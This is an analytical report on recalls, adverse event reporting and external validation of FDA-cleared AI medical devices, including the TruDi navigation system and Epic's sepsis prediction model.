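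Three teams have matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records. One was the team that reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covered 950 devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903, using a count from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

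| Count | Devices | Newest devices from | Recalls up to | Devices recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of 691 devices | 691 | July 2023 | November 2024 | 40 | 5.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | August 2024 | 43 | 4.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 2024 | November 2024 | 60 | 6.3% |

All three teams started from the same official list, so chance explains little of the differences between their results. Timing explains some of them. Every device in the 691-device review had been on the market for at least 15 months when the team searched for recalls. Ren and colleagues stopped counting recalls the day they stopped adding devices, so their newest products had almost no time to fail. Lee and colleagues searched about three months later.

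But three months probably can't account for 17 more recalled devices, so the teams must also have linked recalls to devices differently. Linking them is difficult because one recall can cover several products and one product can have several clearances. Even within the 691-device review, the counts differ slightly, from 40 devices and 113 recalls in the results to 39 and 111 in the discussion.

The number of recalls is much larger than the number of recalled devices. Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls among 60 devices, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall. In the 691-device review, one product, apparently for radiotherapy, accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls. The total number of recalls may therefore reflect a few troubled products more than AI devices in general. The share of devices with at least one recall is the better measure of how common the problem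 is.

None of the three counts shows how many of the recalls were class I, so readers cannot tell dangerous faults from trivial ones.

### Why the simple share is too low

The share of FDA-cleared devices that makers have recalled understates the risk of recall, because it includes devices cleared too recently to have had time to fail. Suppose makers recall 8% of their devices within five years of clearance, and a list contains 500 devices cleared five years ago and 500 cleared last week. The makers have recalled 40 of the older devices and none of the newer ones, so the share is 4%, half the five-year risk.

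Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical research for patients whom doctors have followed for different lengths of time. For each interval after clearance, the researchers take the number of devices that reached that age without a recall (n) and the number of those that then had their first recall (d). The probability of getting from clearance to time t without a recall is the product over all intervals up to t:

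S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

A week-old device contributes to the calculation for one week and then drops out, so it doesn't dilute the risk at later ages.

By this method, 96.6% of AI devices had not been recalled after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The five-year risk is 8.2%, compared with a simple share of 6.3%. The risk of a first recall declines as a device ages. It was about 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that.

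The correction matters more for AI than for most devices because most of the AI devices on the FDA's list are recent. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI devices by July 2025, over 80% of them in the previous five years. The list has since passed 1,600 entries. Dividing today's recalls by the number of devices on today's list therefore gives a recall rate that is too low.

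### Are AI devices recalled twice as often?

News coverage has been more alarming. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report from February 2026, cited Lee and colleagues' finding that 43% of recalls came less than a year after authorisation, and described this as about twice the recall rate of all devices authorised under similar rules. Tom's Hardware then reported that AI devices had twice the baseline recall rate.

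Lee and colleagues did not find that. They found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) occurred within 12 months of clearance, and wrote that this was about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Their comparison concerns when recalls happen, given that they happen at all. An invented example shows how far apart the two ideas can be:

| | AI devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on the market | 1,000 | 1,000 |
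| Recalled at some point | 60 | 110 |
| Of these, recalled in the first year | 26 | 24 |
| First-year share of recalls | 43% | 22% |

The first-year share is twice as high for the AI devices, yet their makers recalled little more than half as many of them.

The doubling itself is in some doubt. Lee and colleagues cite Dubin and colleagues for the comparison, but the text of the Dubin paper gives no first-year share. The newness of AI devices also distorts the figure, because a product on sale for 18 months can only have had early recalls. The survival curve avoids that distortion, and it still puts 3.4 of the 8.2 percentage points of five-year risk in the first year. Early failure therefore seems to be a real feature of AI devices, but it is much less certain that it is twice as marked as in other devices.

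### The fair comparison

Dubin and colleagues followed 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017. Makers had recalled 3,012 of them, or 10.7%, by the end of 2019, and the estimated risk of recall within nine years was 12.6%. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer baseline. It covers 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, of which makers had recalled 5,355, or 11.1%, after a median follow-up of 9.6 years.

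AI devices have had less time to fail, so comparing their 6.3% with these figures would be unfair. It is better to compare devices of the same age. Lee and colleagues' curve shows about 91% of AI devices still free of recall after nine years, a recall risk of about 9%, compared with Dubin and colleagues' 12.6% for 510(k) devices as a whole. The 9% is rough because few AI devices are that old, but the evidence points to a somewhat lower risk for AI devices and does not support the claim that their risk is double.

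The difference is larger when the comparison is with radiology, the field to which about three quarters of AI devices belong. Dubin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 16.1% of radiology devices. Radiology was the only specialty with a significantly higher risk of recall than orthopedics, the reference specialty.

Many radiology devices, though, are scanners with motors, cooling systems and X-ray tubes that can break. Ren and colleagues separated AI products that include hardware from standalone software. Makers had recalled 29 of 239 products with hardware (12.1%) and 14 of 664 software products (2.1%). AI-equipped machines thus have a recall record similar to that of other machines, and the software products lower the overall share.

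The 2.1% figure may be low because software has no battery to overheat or casing to crack, and so has fewer of the faults that lead to recalls. It may also be low because software's faults, such as missed bleeds, are harder to notice.

### How many recalls concern the AI?

The FDA's list includes every device that uses AI in any part, so a recall of an "AI device" may have nothing to do with AI. The 691-device review gives at least one recall reason for each of its 40 recalled products. One product was recalled for its short battery life, and two others because lubricating grease could leave marks on images of the head. Other recalls involved a probe handle that could crack and a scanner loud enough to risk damaging patients' hearing.

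The review attributes 85 of the 113 recalls (75%) to software, but most software in a medical device is ordinary code. Some products could flip an image, so a doctor might mistake left for right. Another could show a different patient's scan for comparison. These faults are dangerous, but programmers made such mistakes long before machine learning. Only one of the 40 products has low sensitivity listed as a software fault, which is the clearest case of a system performing its intended task badly. A few others might also qualify, such as a product that gave incorrect estimates because it included the wrong video frames.

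Lee and colleagues classify 109 of their 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, but that category describes the consequence for the user, not the cause. A flipped image or a badly mixed chemical in a laboratory test can lead to a diagnostic error without any mistake by a learned model.

In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) compared the root causes that companies gave for three groups of 510(k) device recalls: those involving AI devices, those involving software more generally, and those involving all 510(k) devices except those with AI.

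| | All 510(k) devices | Software-related devices | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 43,100 | 9,639 | 162 |
| Cause lies in the software | 9% | 39% | 46% |
| Company still investigating | 9% | 6% | 23% |

By these figures, recalls of AI devices look broadly like recalls of other software. The similarity may be partly due to the large number of open investigations. Without the open cases, software caused 60% of the AI recalls and 41% of the software-related ones. The software group is also an imperfect comparison, because Chen and colleagues assembled it partly by searching the recall records for the word "software", which guarantees a high share of software causes.

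Chen and colleagues list 42 root causes of recalls, from "employee error" to "storage", and none refers to training data or a learned model. If a detector missed bleeds because its developers had trained it on too few elderly patients, the company would probably choose "software design", the same entry it would use for a flipped image. "Software design" accounts for 68 of the 162 AI recalls, and nobody can tell from the coding how many of those were failures of the model.

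Ren and colleagues looked at the problems that users and makers had reported for each device in the United States and 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used the device, 11 of software problems, and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. Wrong output is the closest of these to a failure of the model, but a faulty sensor can also cause it.

### Does missing clinical evidence lead to recalls?

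If poorly tested devices have more recalls, regulators could prevent some failures by asking for more evidence before sale. Lee and colleagues sorted devices by whether the FDA's public summary reported a clinical validation, either on past data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on the study, told MedTech Dive that the missing studies were "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

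The raw figures from Ren and colleagues look similar. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. They had recalled 7.2% of another 180 devices, for which the researchers could not tell whether there was a study.

Most of this threefold difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. They used a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls happen in two groups and equals 1 if there is no difference. For devices with missing information about clinical studies, the ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to more than triple the risk. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

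The type of product could explain much of the difference in recalls between devices with and without a clinical study. In an invented example, makers recall 12% of machines and 2% of software products, whether or not the product has had a clinical study. Machines make up 60% of the devices without a study, because their makers rely on engineering tests, but only 10% of those with one. The recall shares are then 8% without a study and 3% with one, close to the real figures, even though the studies prevented no recalls. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, so product type may account for a good deal of their 2.8 figure.

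Company size creates a similar problem. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. Their odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of private companies (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. It seems at least as likely to me that big companies have more recalls because they sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. Dubin and colleagues name heavier use as a confounder that is hard to adjust for.

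Ren and colleagues' estimate may instead understate the effect of poor testing on recalls. Their model also adjusted for problems reported with each device after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, then adjusting for them hides part of the effect of poor testing. The model also included more than 30 candidate factors, though the data contained only 43 recalled devices, and its statistical method is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero.

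Recalls can be a misleading guide to the strength of the evidence behind a device. Premarket approval requires clinical trials, yet Dubin and colleagues found that devices approved this way had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, probably because they are riskier products and companies and regulators watch them more closely.

Grasel and colleagues built a model to predict which AI devices would be recalled. Its most influential input was the number of patients in clinical trials, and it reached an AUC of 0.961 on held-out devices. But the recalled and unrecalled devices came from datasets with different columns, and the researchers filled the gaps with placeholders and answers from a language model, mostly for the recalled devices. The recall model may therefore have learned to recognise which dataset a device came from.

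A link between missing validation and recalls is plausible, but nobody has established how strong it is or whether it is causal. Clinical testing is worthwhile even without such a link, because hospitals need to know how often a detector fails.

### What a low recall rate leaves out

A five-year recall risk of 8% is decent evidence that most AI devices have not had a fault so obvious that their makers had to act. We can infer little from it about how often the devices are wrong. The bleeding detector with a sensitivity of 80% misses one in five bleeds, but if its label states that figure, the misses don't violate any rule and could continue for ten years without a recall.

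Lee and colleagues' count also excludes software updates that companies did not label as recalls. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 analysis of radiology AI found that 44.9% of devices had received a new software version. Many of those updates presumably added features or supported new scanners, but some may have corrected errors. Companies can also withdraw a product without a formal recall. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a sterilisation implant that its maker took off the market in this way amid safety concerns.

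Recall records give some idea of how long patients are exposed to the faults that lead to recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A detector that reads 50 scans a day in one hospital would read almost 23,000 in that time, though a later update may have introduced the fault. Recalls can also take years to resolve. When Lee and colleagues ended their search, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

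Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault and reporting it. In the 691-device review, makers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with an adverse event report, but only 26 of the 655 without one.

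## Would anyone report a failure?

An adverse event report is a notice to the FDA that a device malfunctioned or may have contributed to an injury or death. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Companies, nurses and patients can all file them, without having to prove that the device was at fault. MAUDE could therefore reveal problems with an AI device long before a recall, or problems that never lead to one. Whether it does depends on who has to report and what they can notice.

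### Who has to report what

Makers have much wider duties than hospitals, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and the maker within 10 working days | To the maker within 10 working days | No duty |
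| Physician's office | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The reporting period starts when the maker or hospital becomes aware of the event. A maker has only five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

Makers write nearly all the reports. In a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, filed between 2015 and October 2021, 241 came from makers, 11 from hospitals and similar facilities, and 14 from volunteers. Makers must evaluate every complaint they receive and decide whether it describes a reportable event. For some devices, the FDA lets makers send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports, so one entry in the database can cover many events. According to Ren and colleagues, 552 of 903 AI devices are eligible for summary reporting.

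Suppose the bleeding detector misses a bleed, the scan waits two hours for a radiologist, and the patient is left with a paralysed arm. For the FDA to learn of the injury, hospital staff have to recognise that the delay made it worse and realise that the software should have flagged the scan. The hospital then has to tell the maker, and the maker has to judge that the case is reportable. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the FDA would hear of one such injury in sixteen. If the delay caused no death or serious injury, the hospital would have no duty to report the miss.

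The FDA tries to get more reports from hospitals through MedSun, a network of over 300 clinical facilities that report device problems online (FDA 2026, August newsletter). These facilities are a small fraction of the places in the United States that use medical devices.

### What MAUDE cannot show

A report gives the product, the type of event, the date and place, standard codes for the problem and its effect on the patient, and a written account. It also has fields for the device's lot number and expiry date, and for whether the manufacturer got the device back to examine it. It has no field for the model's score, the threshold in use or the correct diagnosis, so a reporter who knows these things has to put them in the written account.

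FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often events happen, track changes over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the claim that the device caused the harm may be unverified. The database also lacks a count of uses, so ten reports could come from a hundred scans or from ten million. A company can file a report without admitting that its device was to blame.

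Some companies also report badly. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of medical devices in general that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers said the FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information.

In March 2026 FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to replace the MAUDE database with it in May. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still used MAUDE. The new system should make reports easier to search, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it does not change reporting duties.

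The reports also have to be read by someone with some understanding of the technology. The FDA used to receive about 6 million adverse event reports a year on all its products. Reuters found that the agency has lost many of its AI specialists. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Part of their work was to check whether a model's performance got worse over time. The health department says the FDA is still recruiting people with this expertise.

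### Nineteen devices in twenty have no reports

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 AI devices and searched MAUDE for reports about them in November 2024. It found 489 events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All of them involved 36 devices, and the other 655 had no reports. Of the devices authorised before 2021, 7.1% had a report, compared with only 2.0% of the newer ones, probably in part because the newer ones had been in use for less time.

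Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, built a dataset of 823 cleared devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. That is nearly twice Lin and colleagues' count, although the two lists of devices must overlap heavily. One likely reason for the difference is that reports are hard to match to devices. Lin and colleagues matched them by FDA authorisation number, but the researchers who read the 266 reports could link few reports to such a number, so they also searched by name.

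Better matching might not change the share of devices with reports much. Ren and colleagues searched by maker and device name and found MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 devices, or 5.8%, which is close to the 5.2% from Lin and colleagues.

Two product types account for 63% of the reports that Babic and colleagues found. One is a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, mostly of misidentified microbes. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275 reports, mainly of wrong readings. Their claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, against about 85% for other devices, is hard to believe given their own table. The four product types with the most reports add up to 82%, and four devices could hardly exceed that unless some had reports under several types. Reports on AI devices may therefore be no more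 concentrated than reports on other devices.

Many reports do not necessarily mean a bad product. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two companies may be diligent about reporting. Their users may also report more because they can check the result. A laboratory can identify a microbe by a second method, and a person with diabetes can take another reading. An emergency department has no similarly quick way to check a scan that the software did not flag. Only two of the 943 reports fall under QAS, an FDA product code for radiology triage software such as the bleeding detector.

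A product with few reports is not necessarily safe either. A system for remotely monitoring patients' heart rates also had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

The reports that do exist leave out a lot, and those on AI devices leave out more than most.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
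| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(Babic and colleagues give the 73% figure, but their counts work out to 65%.) The missing locations matter especially for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Without the location, nobody can tell from MAUDE whether ten reports came from ten hospitals or from one with an unusual scanner.

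The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the dataset involved users of the glucose monitor, but the family members who reported them did not connect either death with the device. In another case, HeartFlow's software, which analyzes blood flow to the heart, gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. HeartFlow found that an analyst had made a mistake and the software had not. Babic and colleagues therefore consider "injury" the wrong category, but this is debatable. If the analyst's work is part of what the hospital buys, the product failed the patient even if the software worked correctly.

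### How many reports concern the AI

Most reports on AI devices concern something other than the AI. Of the 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, 184 involved one type of mammography machine, whose problems were mostly mechanical, such as parts that moved without a command. In 82% of all the reports, the device had trouble acquiring data. Usually it captured none, but in 15 cases it captured faulty data, such as images with parts missing. Only 25 reports (9%) described an error in the algorithm. The rest mostly concerned how people used the devices.

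In a separate 2024 review of 429 reports on AI devices, the reviewers judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25%) and could not tell in another 148 (34%). Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The three percentages measure different things, and the Reuters figure would leave out any report where an algorithm was at fault but these terms did not appear.

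Errors in use accounted for 18 of the 266 reports (7%), and 10 of those 18 events harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 events in which the device was at fault. In five reports, a consumer heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms gave a normal result to people who were having heart attacks, which it was not designed to detect. One of them reported delaying going to hospital because of the result. The share of use errors that caused harm may be inflated, since people have little reason to report their own mistake unless someone was hurt.

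Even when someone reports an error by the algorithm, the report may not show whether the algorithm was at fault. According to one report, the algorithm in Sonio Detect, which analyzes ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures". The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and the owner, Samsung Medison, says it does not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed, but did not fully explain each case. Outsiders cannot check the reports or the companies' responses to them.

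### Why a loss of accuracy goes unreported

Suppose hospitals use a detector on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. It now misses 200 ill people instead of 100. If 50 hospitals share these patients equally, each has 20 ill patients and misses four on average instead of two. Hardly anyone would notice, because even at 90% sensitivity a hospital would miss four or more of its 20 about 13% of the time. Six or seven of the 50 hospitals would therefore see such a result by chance.

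Anyone who pooled the cases would see the problem immediately, because they would find 200 misses where they expected about 100, give or take 20. But each adverse event report describes a single event, and no single miss looks different from the misses that happened before. If the label gives a sensitivity of 90%, the maker has told buyers to expect one miss in ten, so each doctor who finds a miss can reasonably assume that it is one of the expected ones.

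Babic and colleagues make the same point about predicted risks. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can call that a malfunction, because the prediction left a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If the device gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them were ill, it would be badly calibrated, but someone would have to look at the whole group to notice. Noticing that a model makes more errors for one group of patients than for another also requires looking at many cases together.

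They also describe a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors are unlikely to report it, since uselessness is not normally a reportable problem, and the maker may never learn of the problem.

A maker has to report a serious injury to which its device may have contributed, even if nothing broke, so diagnostic errors can be reportable. The HeartFlow case shows that such reports do get filed. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, incorrect or imprecise readings were the second most common problem in reports on all devices from April to August 2026, with 156,996 mentions, compared with 11,850 for "Computer Software Problem". So the system can pick up wrong results when the user has something to compare them with. It is much worse at picking up missed diagnoses that are discovered months later in another department or hospital.

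Reporting works best for broken parts. A cracked probe handle is visible and plainly not what the maker intended, and an engineer can examine it. One report may be enough to start an investigation of the whole production batch. A single miss by a learned model rarely shows that anything has changed.

### The TruDi navigation system

The case that has drawn the most attention involves TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The system had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between the change and February 2026, when Reuters published its investigation, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, roughly nine times as many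 per year as before.

The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people. Most allegedly involved wrong information about where the surgeon's instruments were. In one report, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose, and in another, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

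Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot settle the dispute. The reports do not show how many operations used TruDi. If, hypothetically, surgeons had used it in 1,000 operations before the change and 12,500 after, the rate would be 0.8 reports per 100 operations in both periods. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and lawsuits and publicity can prompt people to report events they otherwise would not have reported. The two stroke cases are not fully independent either, because according to the lawsuits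 the same surgeon performed both operations.

Even if the system did mislead surgeons, the AI may not have been the part that failed. Acclarent says the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which TruDi tracked before it had AI. The learned model could still be responsible, for example if it mislabelled an artery or if the update disturbed the tracking. To find out, an investigator would need the software's logs from each operation and a comparison with similar operations without the AI features. MAUDE contains neither. Evidence in the lawsuits might help, but a court order keeps some of it from the public.

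### What silence is worth

European records offer a partial check on MAUDE. When makers correct a device already in use in Europe, they must issue a field safety notice, and national regulators publish these notices on their websites. Ren and colleagues collected the notices from 18 countries. In their table, 41 of the 903 AI devices had at least one notice, and 25 of those 41 had no report in MAUDE, so anyone who relied on MAUDE alone would have seen no sign of a problem with those 25. Some of these gaps may come from faulty matching between the two sets of records or from problems that occurred only in Europe.

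We can also use their data to estimate how reassuring it is when a device has neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice.

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 22 | 804 | 2.7% |
| At least one report or notice | 21 | 56 | 27.3% |
| All devices | 43 | 860 | 4.8% |

A report or notice is a strong warning sign, but the absence of both is only mildly reassuring. Of the devices with neither, 2.7% were recalled, compared with 4.8% overall, and half of the recalled devices had neither. These figures probably overstate how well the absence of both would forecast that a device won't be recalled, because a European notice may announce the same correction that the FDA counts as a recall.

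Recalled faults are also the ones that somebody noticed. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence against a loss of accuracy, because a loss of accuracy is less likely to be reported. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that a device has a cracking part. Cracks lead to a report 90% of the time, and devices without cracks are reported 2% of the time. If no report appears, the hospital can lower its estimate from 20% to about 2.5%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 20% chance that its detector's sensitivity has fallen by ten points, but such a fall would lead to a report only 5% of the time. With the same 2% rate of false reports, the absence of a report lowers that estimate only to 19.5%.

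## Does a model work at hospitals it was not trained on?

External validation can show that a model is less accurate in one hospital than in another, which adverse event reports are unlikely to do. One of the most closely studied cases is the Epic Sepsis Model, the predictor whose inputs included antibiotics that physicians had already prescribed.

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. It multiplies each item in a patient's record, such as a laboratory result or a drug order, by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk score.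 It updates the score every 15 minutes.

### What the Michigan test found

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical center. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the hospitalisations with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

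Most of those 843 alerts were of little use, because physicians had given timely antibiotics anyway to all but 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis. By that count, staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one the alert could have helped.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

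The complaint about the threshold is weak, because the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The point about the 183 patients is fairer, since finding them might justify many false alarms. But a hospital can't judge that without knowing how many false alarms to expect.

### What counts as sepsis?

A better defence for Epic is that the two sides were measuring different things. Physicians often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, so researchers have to choose a definition and apply it to the records afterwards. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after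 a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern US. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. This 0.09 spread is about half the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Some of the original model's apparent failure in Michigan may therefore have come from the change of definition rather than the change of hospital.

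Outside tests of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The study with the highest AUC identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had.

The lowest figure comes from a second Michigan study and is harder to excuse. The researchers first counted all scores before the onset of sepsis and got an AUC of 0.62. When they counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Both calculations used the same definition of sepsis, so the definition can't explain the fall. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports the researchers' conclusion that the model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before they received treatment. Much of its apparent accuracy came from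 physicians' orders, which reflected their own suspicions of sepsis.

### Which hospitals did worse

In 2023, researchers compared the original model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes the individual results.

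| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At hospitals A and B, which had about 40% of encounters, the model was barely better than chance. It also did badly at hospital H, where the rate of sepsis was middling, so differences in the sepsis rate don't fully explain the poor results.

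AUCs were lower at hospitals with more sepsis, more likely because their patients are sicker in general than because of the sepsis rate, since a higher rate of disease does not lower an AUC by itself. Fever and a racing heart are unusual in someone with a sprained ankle, but a cancer patient may have both without having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group. For predicting sepsis in the next eight hours, the revised model's AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

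This makes AUCs from different hospitals hard to compare, because each is an average over the kinds of patients the hospital sees. If a share *w* of the patients without sepsis went home from the emergency department and the rest stayed, then

AUC = *w* × AUC(against those who went home) + (1 − *w*) × AUC(against those who stayed).

Suppose a model ranks a patient with sepsis above one who went home 97% of the time, and above one who stayed 75% of the time. A hospital that sends three quarters of its patients home will measure an AUC of 0.915. A hospital that sends only a quarter home will measure 0.805. The model is equally good at both hospitals with each kind of patient, and a nurse on a ward gets the 75% in either case. (The numbers are invented, but at Mass General Brigham the revised model's overall AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.)

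However, the model has also performed poorly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model on 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. The model's sensitivity for sepsis within six hours of an alert was 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes, because half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

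### A model that each hospital trains

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. More importantly, each hospital can train the model on its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original and revised versions of a sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the revised model locally. The revised model did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score.

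| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

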